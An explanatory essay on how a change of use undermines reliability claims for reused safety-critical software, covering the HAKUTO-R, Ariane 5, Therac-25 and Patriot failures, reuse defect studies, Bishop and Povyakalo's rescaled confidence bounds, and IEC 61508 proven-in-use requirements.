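The Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, the right speed for just above the ground, when it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant, then fell. SpaceNews reported an impact speed of more than 100 metres per second.

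ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) traces the crash to a safeguard. The lander calculated its altitude from its own motion and compared the result with a sensor's measurements of the distance to the ground. If the two differed by too much, the software treated the sensor as faulty and stopped using it. As the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The new reading was correct, but the software rejected it and ignored the sensor for the rest of the descent. The calculated altitude reached zero about 5 kilometres too early.

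When ispace completed its critical design review in February 2021, the landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters. The company later moved the site to Atlas Crater. Ryo Ujiie, its chief technology officer, told reporters that the move was meant to maximise the mission's benefit to ispace and the customers whose equipment it carried. Engineers ran many landing simulations, but ispace found that these did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. Another company, Draper, had developed the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame on ispace's behalf because the failure came from requirements ispace had set.

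This was ispace's first mission, so the case concerns a validated design taken to a new site rather than software with a flight record. The engineers had no earlier landing to learn from, but the change of site should have prompted them to check every assumption about terrain. Anyone planning the route could have compared the height of the crater rim with the largest jump in altitude that the filter would accept.

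### What changed in each case

The four systems differ in what changed, and so in which check would have helped most:

| System | What the earlier evidence covered | What changed | A check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Flights of Ariane 4 | Input values | One simulated flight with the real unit and the new trajectory |
| Therac-25 | Older machines with hardware interlocks | Surrounding safeguards | Tests of the software with the interlocks disconnected |
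| Patriot | Short periods of running, against slower targets | Running time and target speed | A long run, or a calculation from the Israeli data |
| HAKUTO-R | A design made for a landing on a plain | Terrain | A simulated descent over the crater rim |

On Ariane 5 and HAKUTO-R, a condition that had been absent or very unlikely in the earlier use became part of every planned flight, so one realistic test would probably have exposed the fault. A Patriot battery would have passed any number of short tests, because its fault depended on how long the system had been running. The Army had to recognise that the hours since the last restart were part of the input, just as the date is for a program that mishandles 29 February.

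The Therac-25 case is harder because the usage profile need not have changed at all. A hospital could have treated the same patients with the same prescriptions on a Therac-20 and a Therac-25, and the software error would have been dangerous only on the Therac-25. Because the error depended on timing, many tests could also have passed before one exposed it. An engineer comparing two uses therefore has to ask what inputs the software will receive and also what used to catch its mistakes.

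### Defect rates in reused code

People investigated these four cases because they ended in accidents. No board of inquiry publishes a report when a company reuses a program without trouble, so the cases can show how a change of use causes failure, but not what proportion of reused programs fail.

Studies of whole projects avoid this selection. Selby (2005), in *Enabling reuse-based software development of large-scale systems*, examined 25 systems of 3,000 to 112,000 lines of code from a NASA environment where developers routinely reused software. The developers had taken 32% of the software from earlier systems, with or without changes. Selby divided 2,954 modules into four classes: new, reused with major revision (at least 25% changed), reused with slight revision, and reused unchanged. Selby (2008), in *Systems and Software Design Principles for Large-Scale Mission-Critical Embedded Products*,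 gives the average number of faults in each class.

The classes differ partly because of the kind of module that people reuse. The unchanged modules were small and had few connections to other modules, so they had fewer places for faults. But they also had the fewest faults per line, so their size does not explain the whole difference.

Thomas, Delis and Basili (1997), in *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment*, studied seven NASA simulators written in the language Ada. Developers recorded whether each component was new or reused when they created it, so a later repair could not move it into another class. The researchers then counted the errors that developers found between the first tests of individual units and the final acceptance test. The results of the two studies are similar:

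| Origin of the code | Selby: faults per module | Thomas and colleagues: errors per 1,000 statements | Of these, found in system and acceptance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1.28 | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| Major revision | 1.18 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Slight revision | 0.58 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Unchanged | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Code reused unchanged had less than a tenth as many errors as new code, but code reused with extensive modification showed no clear benefit. Component size does not explain the result in the Ada projects, because smaller components there generally had higher defect densities. Errors in unchanged components were harder to correct, with 22% taking more than a day, compared with 10% in new components. Thomas and colleagues suggest that earlier projects had already removed the easy errors, or that developers knew the reused code less well. Total repair effort per statement was still 88% lower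 for unchanged components than for new ones.

The evidence extends beyond NASA. *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse* (Mohagheghi and Conradi, 2007) reviews eleven quantitative studies in industry, found by searching journals and conferences from 1994 to 2005. Six of them measured defects, faults or errors relative to code size. Five of the six found significantly lower rates with systematic reuse, and the other also found a lower rate but was too small for a significance test. In two Hewlett-Packard products, reused code had less than a quarter of the defect density of other code.

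The review found one result unfavorable to reuse, and it bears on safety. In a large telecom product, reused components had roughly half the fault density of the others, but a larger share of their faults were severe (37%, compared with 27%). The reused components still had a lower density of severe faults, because their lower overall fault density outweighed the larger severe share.

All eleven studies were observational. Mohagheghi and Conradi also suspect that successful reuse is published more often than failed reuse, so the published studies may be biased in the opposite direction from the accident reports. *What software reuse benefits have been transferred to the industry*, a survey that selected 49 studies from 2,413 papers, also describes evidence of benefits in industry as scarce. Still, the studies' agreement on defect density is good evidence that planned reuse within one organisation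 usually produces code with fewer faults.

### Fewer faults and more failures

Defect density is the number of faults found divided by the amount of code. A fault adds the same amount to the density whether it is on a path the system takes every day or one it never takes. The probability of failure on demand, however, depends on how often a particular use reaches the remaining faults.

Suppose a new module and a reused one have the same length. The new module has 130 remaining faults, each of which causes a failure on one demand in 10 million. If the faults act separately, the module fails on about 1.3 demands in 100,000. The reused module has only 12 faults. Eleven cause failures just as rarely, but the twelfth causes a failure under a condition that never occurred in the old use and occurs on 1% of demands in the new one. The reused module therefore fails about 770 times as often as the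 new one, despite having less than a tenth as many faults. On Ariane 5, a single unprotected conversion made failure almost certain.

It is also unclear how a count of faults per line should include a mismatch between correct code and a new use. The NASA studies counted a fault in a module when developers had to change it to correct an error. HAKUTO-R's filter worked as its designers intended when it rejected a large jump in altitude. The mistake was applying that rule to a route over a crater rim, and engineers could have corrected it by changing the filter, the requirements or the route.

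Despite these differences, the NASA results are still relevant to new uses. Developers tested the reused components inside each new system, so the tests had a chance to expose assumptions that no longer held. That chance depended on how well the tests represented the new use. The projects were also similar to one another, since all seven Ada systems were simulators from the same NASA division. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the type of application changed substantially in that division, reuse without modification fell below 10% in Fortran projects but was 40 to 50% in Ada projects, whose components took adjustable parameters. Developers had apparently judged that much of the old code no longer fitted. The low defect rates therefore apply to components that people chose to reuse, mostly where the new job resembled the old one.

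The outcomes that Mohagheghi and Conradi list do not include a failure rate in operation. The closest is customer complaints per line of code, which were 44% lower in an accounting product built with a library designed for accounting than in a similar product built without one. To find out how often a change of use causes failures, researchers would have to record how the new usage profile differed from the old and count failures per demand.

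Leveson and Turner argue that a complete rewrite with a clean, simple design is in many cases safer than reusing old code, but in the NASA figures, new code entered testing with about ten times as many errors as code reused unchanged. A rewrite is therefore safer only if it removes enough old assumptions and complexity to outweigh those extra errors. Independent safeguards can protect against errors in either kind of code. When AECL redesigned the Therac-25 after the 1987 recall, it added hardware protection against software errors.

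## How a failure probability changes when usage changes

At the first of the two invented plants, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The claim is false at the second plant, where pressure losses make up 11% of demands, compared with 1% at the first. Engineers who know both usage profiles can correct the claim without running another test.

Peter Bishop, of City University in London and the safety consultancy Adelard, developed two methods for calculating how a program's failure probability changes when its usage changes. The older method compares how often each piece of the program's code runs in the tests and in the new use. The newer one, which he published with Andrey Povyakalo, makes the same comparison for how often each demand class occurs.

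### The worst case that a clean record allows

Bishop and Povyakalo start from a record of $n_i$ clean tests of class $i$, with $N$ tests in all. If the system fails on class $i$ with probability $q_i$, the probability that it passes every test is

$$(1-q_1)^{n_1}(1-q_2)^{n_2}\dots(1-q_m)^{n_m}$$

Any combination of $q_i$ is still plausible if it keeps this product at or above $\alpha$, the same threshold as in the plain bound. In a new use with proportions $p_i$, the probability of failure on demand is the sum of the $q_i$ weighted by the $p_i$. The confidence bound is the largest value of this sum over all plausible combinations.

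A computer can find that maximum for any given case, but there is no simple exact formula for it. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace each $(1-q_i)^{n_i}$ with $e^{-q_i n_i}$, which is never smaller. This lets in a few extra combinations as plausible, so the resulting bound may be too high but cannot be too low. After taking logarithms, the condition becomes

$$q_1 n_1 + q_2 n_2 + \dots + q_m n_m \le \ln(1/\alpha)$$

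The right-hand side works like a budget, about 3 at 95% confidence, for making the system as bad as the record permits. Raising $q_i$ uses up the budget in proportion to $n_i$ and adds to the failure probability in proportion to $p_i$. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the largest $p_i/n_i$, which is the class with the fewest tests for its share of the new use:

$$Q \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha)$$

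No $q_i$ can exceed 1, so a class with fewer than three tests (or fewer than five at 99% confidence) cannot use the whole budget. In that case the formula's limit is still valid, but higher than necessary.

If the tests followed the new profile exactly, each $n_i$ would equal $N p_i$ and the formula would shrink to $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$, the bound for an unchanged profile. Write $\hat p_i = n_i/N$ for the share of the tests that went to class $i$. Dividing the new bound by the plain one gives the *scale factor*, the number by which engineers must multiply the bound when usage changes:

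$$S = \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right)$$

The factor $S$ is the same at every confidence level. Equivalently, the $N$ tests count as only $N/S$ tests in the new use. If 1% of the 3,000 tests at the first plant were pressure losses, $S$ for the second plant is 11. The tests then count as about 270, and the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 91. The true probability is about 1 in 900, so the corrected bound is true but loose.

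The scale factor can never be less than 1, because both sets of shares add up to one, so if they differ, at least one class's share must have grown. A system that moved from the second plant to the first would become ten times more reliable, but the bound on its failure probability would rise by 11%, because slow temperature rises would go from 89% to 99% of demands. The testers saw no failures, so they do not know which class the failures are in and must allow for them being in the one that grew.

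### Six tests of a class that became common

Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with five demand classes and 3,000 clean tests. In the new use, ten percentage points of the demands move from class 5 to class 3:

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share of new use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
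| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

While the use matches the tests, the 95% bound is just under 0.001. After the shift, the scale factor is 51 and the formula gives 0.051. The exact maximum, found by computer, is 0.040, which is easy to check by hand. Six clean tests of a class give a 95% upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/6}$, or 39%, on its failure probability, and multiplying that by the class's 10.2% share of the new use gives 4.0%. The formula's result is too high because the exponential approximation is inaccurate when a class has so few tests.

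So the bound is 40 times higher, although the system may be perfect on class 3. Six tests are too few to show whether it is.

Bishop and Povyakalo warn against an earlier formula by W. Ehrenberger, which multiplies $\ln(1/\alpha)$ by the sum of the $p_i^2/n_i$. This is the failure probability that results from dividing the budget among the classes in proportion to their new shares. It is one plausible combination, but usually not the worst. In this example it comes to about 0.006, far below the true bound of 0.040. (They print 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$.)

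Extra tests can restore the lost confidence. Suppose the engineers run 300 more tests of class 3, 10% on top of the original 3,000, and all of them pass. Class 3 now has 306 tests, and the bound for this new use returns to 0.001. If the engineers do not know which class's share will grow by ten points, the worst case is now class 1, which has 234 tests and could rise to 17.8% of use. The bound would then be 0.0023. Keeping it at 0.001 against a ten-point rise in any class takes 300 extra tests of every class, or 1,500 in total. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first 300 tests, provided they go to the class with the fewest tests.

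A precaution that requires fewer tests is to set a minimum number per class. With 50 very rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, engineers would add at most 250 tests to the 4,600 they need for a 1-in-1,000 claim at 99% confidence. But this protects the bound only while each rare class stays below about 5 in 4,600, or 0.1%, of demands. Engineers who know nothing about the future mix can instead test each class as though every demand might belong to it. For a 1-in-1,000 claim at 95% confidence, that means 3,000 failure-free tests per class, or 15,000 for five classes.

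All of this requires knowing the $p_i$, or at least their limits, and mistakes matter most for rare classes. If engineers expect a class once in a million demands but it occurs once in 10,000, the bound can rise about a hundredfold, even though the estimate was off by only a hundredth of a percentage point. In *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a 2017 mailing-list discussion, Bishop notes that an input profile can be defined "in certain highly constrained situations". His example is nuclear protection, where a safety analysis of the plant gives the frequency of each kind of incident.

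### Classes that nobody tested

If a class has no tests, $p_i/n_i$ involves a division by zero, but the budget still gives an answer. Raising $q_i$ to 1 uses up none of the budget, because no test of that class could have failed. The worst case therefore includes the whole share of demands that belong to untested classes, with the full budget left over for the tested ones. If $p_0$ is the untested share, then

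$$Q \le p_0 + \max_{\text{tested } i}\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha)$$

Without the six tests of class 3, the bound in the new use would be 0.102 plus 0.001, or about 0.103. The six tests lower it to 0.040, and thirty would lower it to about 0.010. Even in the old use, where class 3 makes up only 0.2% of demands, leaving that class untested would triple the bound to 0.003. More tests of the other classes reduce only the 0.001 term. A supplier with a record of a billion failure-free demands cannot use that record alone to claim a failure probability below the share of demands the record never covered.

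On Ariane 5 that share was 100%. If flights on the Ariane 4 trajectory are one class and flights on the Ariane 5 trajectory are another, the second class had no previous flights and made up all the new use, so the bound is 1. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) credit the navigation component with all 116 missions that Ariane 4 flew, but still conclude that the change of environment would have invalidated any argument from that record. Ladkin, quoted by Bishop (2013) in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, describes the two distributions of inputs as intersecting only "in the null set".

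A bound of 1 means that the flight record supports no claim about the new trajectory, including a prediction of failure, so the engineers have to find evidence elsewhere. Three simulated flights on that trajectory without a failure would have lowered the bound to 0.63, and thirty would have lowered it to about 0.10, but the first simulated flight would have failed.

The formula also works for systems that run continuously, with failure-free hours in place of tests and a failure rate per hour in place of a probability. For the Patriot, operation more than 20 hours after a restart could be a separate class, with almost no record from the short runs that the Army had planned. Because a rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, a class with no recorded hours would leave the failure rate with no upper bound.

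In both cases the answer depends on where the analyst sets the boundary between classes. An analyst who put all launches in one class would get a scale factor of 1 and apply the Ariane 4 claim to Ariane 5 unchanged.

### Counting how often each piece of code runs

An analyst can look inside the program instead of sorting demands into classes. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) divides the code into segments, each a sequence of instructions without branches, and counts how often each segment runs.

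The bound that he rescales is different from the one for a clean run. It applies to a program whose developers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes a failure on a proportion $\lambda$ of tests has a probability of $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$ of surviving $T$ tests and then causing a failure on the next. If $\lambda$ is large, the developers will probably have found the fault already, and if it is tiny, the fault hardly matters. The product is greatest when $\lambda$ is $1/(T+1)$, and even then it is less than $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. If the program began with $F$ faults, the expected probability of failure after $T$ tests is therefore below

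$$\frac{F}{eT}$$

With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is about 1 in 2,300. The method requires an estimate of the number of faults. It bounds an average, while the clean-run method gives a limit at a stated level of confidence.

To adjust the bound for a new use, Bishop assumes that each fault sits in a single segment, that a fault is equally likely to be in any line, and that it causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. Let $x_j$ be the number of times segment $j$ runs per test, $x'_j$ the number of times it runs per demand in the new use, $L_j$ its length in lines and $L$ the length of the program. The scale factor is then

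$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\cdot\frac{x'_j}{x_j}$$

This is the increase in use of each line, averaged over all the lines. Bishop illustrates it with a program of three ten-line segments: a root that always runs, followed by one of two branches. In one profile the branches run equally often, and in the other they run 99% and 1% of the time:

| Segment | Increase in use: tested evenly, used unevenly | Increase in use: tested unevenly, used evenly |
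|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 |
| Branch A | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| Branch B | 0.02 | 50 |
| Average (scale factor) | 1 | 17.2 |

After even testing, the heavier use of branch A exactly offsets the lighter use of branch B, and the bound does not change. After uneven testing, branch B runs 50 times as often in use as it did in the tests, and this increase dominates the average. Unlike the factor for demand classes, this factor can also fall below 1. If one branch runs 30% of the time in testing and the other 70%, and only the second runs in use, the factor is 0.81.

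The factor of 1 depends on averaging over the places where a fault might be. If the program has a single fault and it is in branch A, the failure rate nearly doubles. Bishop and Povyakalo later extended their rule to code segments, using the largest increase instead of the average. In the same example, this rule gives a factor of 1.98 after even testing and 50 after uneven testing. An analyst who does not want to assume that faults are spread evenly over the code should use these larger figures.

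### Fair testing

Bishop calls a test profile "fair" if the average factor stays at 1 however people use the program afterwards. In a program made only of branches, testers can achieve this by dividing the runs that reach each branch in proportion to the amount of code reachable only from each side. With 30 lines on the left and 140 on the right, 3 of every 17 runs should go left and the other 14 right.

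Real programs have features that prevent this. If a loop runs more times in the new use than in testing, all the code inside it runs more often, and other code doesn't necessarily run less often to offset the increase. Several parts of a program may call the same subroutine, so a change in one part upsets the balance in the others. Decisions may also be linked. For example, a fair profile might require a variable to exceed 10 on half of the runs and 20 on 90% of them, which is impossible because every number above 20 is also above 10.

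Ordinary service does not provide fair testing either, since customers run the parts of the program they need. Bishop adds that use under several different profiles comes a bit closer to fair testing. This is a reason to value a record from many customers who use the program differently over an equally long record from one.

Bishop favours keeping realistic tests rather than replacing them with fair ones, because his assumptions are debatable and fair profiles are very hard to construct. He suggests adding tests for the segments that run least. Testing modules separately can supply some of these runs. He also suggests monitoring which segments run in service, so that engineers can adjust the bound if the pattern changes.

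If a segment never ran in testing, its $x_j$ is zero, and dividing by it would make the factor infinite. Bishop therefore treats the segment as though it had run $1/(eT)$ times per test. He reasons that any fault in it may cause a failure every time the segment runs, but a short segment probably contains no fault. This is less conservative than the rule for untested demand classes, which allows for failure on every demand in the class.

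### Three programs with known faults

Bishop first tried the method on a program that calculates a reactor's power from sensor readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran it 10,000 times on each of three kinds of random input: uniform, where all values were equally likely; central, where most were near the middle of their range; and extreme, where most were near the ends. These are the scale factors for each combination:

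| Inputs in testing | Used with uniform inputs | Used with extreme inputs | Used with central inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Extreme | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 |
| Central | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 |

Much of the program's logic checks for values near the ends of their range, and central inputs seldom reach it. Six of the 140 segments that could run never ran on central inputs. The bound for a program tested mainly on central inputs could therefore rise by a factor of 346 when usage changed, while the bound for one tested on uniform inputs barely changed. Bishop also calculated an upper limit on this factor for any later use, by assuming that every segment runs as often as possible. The limit was 6.6 after uniform testing and 1,059 after central testing. It was lowest, at 5.0, after testing with a mild bias towards extreme values.

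The large factors are predictions from counts of code, not measured increases in failures. To check the method, Bishop measured how often each of 12 known faults caused a failure under each kind of input, then calculated what would happen if developers tested with one kind and users supplied another. The failure probability rose steeply when testing used central inputs and users supplied uniform ones, but it stayed below the rescaled bound. It fell when the two were swapped. He did not plot the change in inputs that gave the factor of 346. That factor may be too low because he gives segments that never ran a substitute rate of 0.00037 per test, ten times what his formula yields for 10,000 tests.

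His other program came from the European Space Agency and calculated the performance of antenna arrays. It had 28 known faults, and the factors between two test profiles were only 1.1 and 3.8. The failure probabilities stayed within the bounds here too.

Bishop's *Estimating PLC logic program reliability* describes a later, harder test of the method on industrial control logic that drove a mechanical device and had six known faults. The logic was a network of gates instead of a sequence of instructions, so he counted how often each combination of outputs occurred. One set of tests switched each input on or off at random with equal probability. For a more balanced set, he chose input probabilities so that a change in a single input would often change an output.

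For a switch from random to balanced inputs, the average scale factor was 1,893, and the failure probability would have exceeded a bound based on that average. It stayed narrowly within a bound based on a factor of 3,775, which Bishop got by assuming that the six faults affected the six output combinations whose use had grown most. The sum of the six faults' failure rates rose about 2,500-fold, more than the average factor, so the faults were concentrated in the parts that the random inputs had seldom reached. That is plausible in general, since testers find the faults in the parts that run often. For a switch from balanced testing to random inputs, the pessimistic factor was only 1.3, and the failure probability fell by two orders of magnitude.

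These trials reasonably support the conclusion that testing the least-used parts of a program makes its reliability less sensitive to a change of use. They give weaker support for using the average scale factor as a safe correction, because it failed in one program out of three. Bishop tested the method only on switches between artificial input distributions, not on a program that a customer had moved from one job to another.

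### The same code with different values

Counts of code would not have helped on Ariane 5. As Lions found, Ariane 5 let the alignment function run for as long after lift-off as Ariane 4 had, so the unprotected conversion ran about as often as before, and so did the rest of the unit's software. An engineer who worked out the $x'_j$ from the flight schedule would have found a scale factor close to 1, for a change that took the failure probability from practically zero to nearly one. (An engineer who measured them by running the software on the new trajectory would have had no need of the factor, because the run would have failed.)

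Bishop acknowledges in the 2002 paper that a fault's failure rate can change even when its code segment runs exactly as often as before, if more of the values reaching the segment cause a failure. He assumes that this does not happen. The assumption is reasonable when a new use mainly involves different functions, as with the maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, where code that had never run begins to run. It fails when the new use runs the same functions on different input values.

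The method based on demand classes has a similar weakness. It corrects for any change in the $p_i$ but not for a change within a class, which alters the $q_i$. If engineers could show that $q_i$ would grow by no more than a factor $r_i$, they could replace $p_i/n_i$ with $p_i r_i/n_i$ and the bound would still be valid. But the test counts contain no information about $r_i$. It can be very large when a system almost never fails on a class under the old usage and the new demands in that class fall mostly where the system fails.

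The obvious remedy is to divide the classes more finely, so that demands that differ within a class are counted separately. Suppose that 27 of the 30 pressure losses in the first plant's 3,000 tests were gradual and 3 were steep, and that half of the pressure losses at the second plant are steep. With a single class for pressure losses, the bound on the failure probability at the second plant is about 1 in 91. With two classes, steep losses make up 5.5% of demands but were tested only three times, and the exact bound is about 1 in 29. The second bound is the right one to use if steepness affects the chance of failure. If it does not, the finer division makes the bound about three times as high as it needs to be.

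Analysts can't divide demands too finely, because each class needs its own tests. If every distinct input were a class, nearly all classes would have no tests and the bound would be close to 1. Analysts therefore have to group demands that they believe are equally difficult for the system, and they base that belief on engineering knowledge, not on the number of clean runs.

Recent methods for AI systems apply the same weighted sum to a model's deployment and have the same problem. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, choose their classes so that demands within each one are exchangeable in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, proposes using the usage profile for how often each kind of demand occurs and a separate distribution for how often each concrete form of it occurs. This includes the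 within-class change in the calculation, but someone still has to determine the second distribution for the new use.

For conventional software, the Ariane inquiry recommended a more direct check, which is to identify every assumption the code makes about the values it receives and verify the range each internal variable can take. On Ariane 5, this would have exposed the within-class change without any statistics. The check is less useful when every value stays inside its permitted range. Ladkin's hypothetical temperature sensor, for example, failed at temperatures its specification allowed.

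## When past operation counts as evidence for a new use

Engineers need figures for both usage profiles to rescale a bound, and buyers of industrial equipment seldom have them. Safety standards use a simpler test, which is whether the old use matches the new one closely enough for the old record to count. For software, the required match has become stricter since 2010. Some reliability researchers think it is now too strict, and they have calculated how much evidence a record from a slightly different use provides.

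### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic equipment that performs safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It assigns each function a *safety integrity level* from 1 to 4 (the strictest), which limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The 2010 edition gives companies three ways to justify building such a function partly from existing software. They can show that the original developers followed the standard, assess the finished software, or claim that it is proven in use.

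*Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Omron, reproduces IEC's explanation of claims based on past operation, written in 2005 for the first edition of its standard. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close". If they differ in any way, the company making the claim has to show by analysis and testing that undiscovered design faults are unlikely enough for the required safety level. The claimed failure rate also needs a sound statistical basis and adequate data collection. Assessors should consider how complex and novel the component is, and how serious its failure would be. A successful claim covers only design faults, so the company must still calculate the risk of random hardware failures.

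Had the Ariane 5 project followed such a rule, its engineers would have had to test the navigation unit on the new trajectory.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the records a plant operator must hold to meet these conditions. The operator needs a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, and records of each device's operating hours and firmware revisions. The operator also needs evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable" and that the manufacturer controls quality and product versions. The Association, a British industry group, calls these requirements "very demanding" and warns users to read the standard closely before choosing this route. A supplier may do the assessment, but the operator remains responsible for it.

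Most of this list suits a valve or a pressure switch better than a program. The 2010 edition has the same bias. For claims that software is proven in use, its part on software refers readers to a clause in the part on complete systems and hardware, which itself excludes software.

### 460,000 hours without a failure

For equipment that runs continuously, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The bound for clean tests applies with hours in place of demands, so supporting a limit of $\lambda$ failures per hour at 99% confidence takes a clean record of $T$ hours, where

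$$T = \frac{\ln 100}{\lambda} \approx \frac{4.6}{\lambda}$$

Level 1 allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so it takes about 460,000 failure-free hours to give 99% confidence that the mean time between failures is at least 100,000 hours. This does not mean 99% confidence that the software will run for its next 100,000 hours without failing, because software that fails at exactly the permitted rate has only a 37% chance of doing so.

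Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the hours for all four levels. The last two columns convert them into calendar time:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | One unit | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 4.6 million | 525 years | 6 months |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
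| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 460 million | 52,500 years | 53 years |

Several decades of operation can therefore be weaker evidence than they sound. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls reviewing a claim for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two companies argued that their software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One copy running continuously for fifty years accumulates about 438,000 hours, slightly too few for level 1 at 99% confidence. Hours from additional copies would count only if all the copies ran the same version.

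Large fleets collect hours quickly, but they may miss faults that depend on calendar time or on the time since a restart. A thousand units that start in March reach 460,000 hours before the end of the month, but none has run on 29 February. If operators restart every unit daily, the fleet's hours also provide no evidence about a fault like the Patriot's, which grew for as long as the system stayed on.

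Carmakers have the largest fleets. Their standard, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, but for the most critical functions the rate of incidents must be below 1 in a billion hours. Since $\ln(1/0.3)$ is about 1.2, demonstrating this takes 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars driven for an hour a day would need a little over three years. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, finds little justification in the standard for its figures.

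### From "sufficiently similar" to identical

Hours of past operation count as evidence only if the new use matches the old one. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 required only "sufficiently similar" use, and under that wording the assessor in Ladkin's invented case accepted the temperature sensor that later failed every two weeks. In July 2013, in the message Loebl was answering, Ladkin announced that a German standards committee had drafted stricter conditions for software. The committee had tried to specify when the future use would have the same statistical properties as the recorded use.

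IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) adopted that approach in a technical specification for reused software. It covers only claims for levels 1 and 2. The supplier must document every combination of input data, order of execution and timing that will occur in the new use, and show that these combinations occurred in the old use "with the same relative frequency". Input data includes anything the hardware generates, such as diagnostic signals. The hardware and the demand profiles must be identical.

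Ladkin's sensor would have failed this test in several ways. It had new peripheral chips, the chips' error signals counted as inputs, and it was exposed to extreme heat far more often than before.

Few programs could satisfy the 2016 conditions literally. According to the specification, a demonstration may be difficult when the inputs include analogue measurements or a clock signal, so the case would not be easy to make for most software that reads sensors. The suggested approach is to divide the input data mathematically, in effect into demand classes. An assessor could then compare how often each class occurs instead of each input, but matching frequencies would not rule out a change within a class.

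IEC has now moved these rules into the third edition of the standard, where changes to Part 3, on software, extend them to *systematic capability* 3 and 4 (IEC, 2026). A component's systematic capability is the highest safety integrity level for which its protection against design faults is good enough, so the rules now cover the two strictest levels. A purely statistical claim at those levels would need the 46 million or 460 million hours in the table.

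According to IEC (2026), the new edition also revises Annex D of Part 7, the statistical guidance on "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples. Ladkin and Littlewood had called the 2010 version sparse and sometimes misleading, and wrote their own paper to replace it. In IEC (2025), a draft of Part 7, the annex has one section on when operating history is an effective guide to future use and another on the difficulties of modelling software statistically.

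The final vote on both parts closed on 13 November 2026. IEC still listed them as in development after the vote, so the 2010 edition remained current. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The new edition will give little direct help with AI. The draft of Part 3 that went out for an earlier vote, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), only refers readers to outside guidance on it.

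### Whether a near match should count

Ladkin and Littlewood show how hard the strict condition is to meet through the example of a client who wants to use an operating system at level 3. The client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice what the table requires. But an operating system carries information in memory from one task to the next, so a single trial lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input includes everything that arrives during that time and when it arrives. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice. The new use would have to repeat the old collection of sequences, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could demonstrate that it will. Even start-up may not restore the same state. In an anecdote they relay, the Linux kernel left part of its memory uncleared at start-up because the random-number generator used the leftover contents.

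*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter in a volume from Bielefeld, concludes that the conditions are "all but inapplicable in most cases for software". It firmly rejects the idea that assessors could relax them a little in return for a little less confidence. Software contains many points where a tiny difference in a value sends the program down another path, so a slightly different profile may produce very different behaviour.

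This argument holds for a program's response to a single input, but only partly for failure probabilities. If a new use only adds untested demands to the old profile, the upper bound on the failure probability rises by no more than those demands' share of all demands. When 1 demand in 1,000 is new, a bound of 1 failure in 1,000 demands rises to 1 in 500, which may still be useful. A bound of 1 in 100,000 rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 1,000.

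The refusal is therefore justified for strict claims but too broad for modest ones. It is also justified when every demand changes slightly, because the untested share is then 100%, as it was on Ariane 5. For example, if all the readings from a sensor shift by a tenth of a degree, the program may never have processed any of the new values, even though the change may seem small to an engineer.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it reasonable to call the strict rule "too Draconian". They agree that after a small change the old record is no longer a sample from the process the assessor wants to predict, and that such a change can ruin reliability. But they consider this rare, so the old record is still relevant, though less so than before. Discarding it does the most harm when the target is so strict that operating evidence is always scarce.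 They do not count how often a small change ruins reliability, and neither do the studies of reused code.

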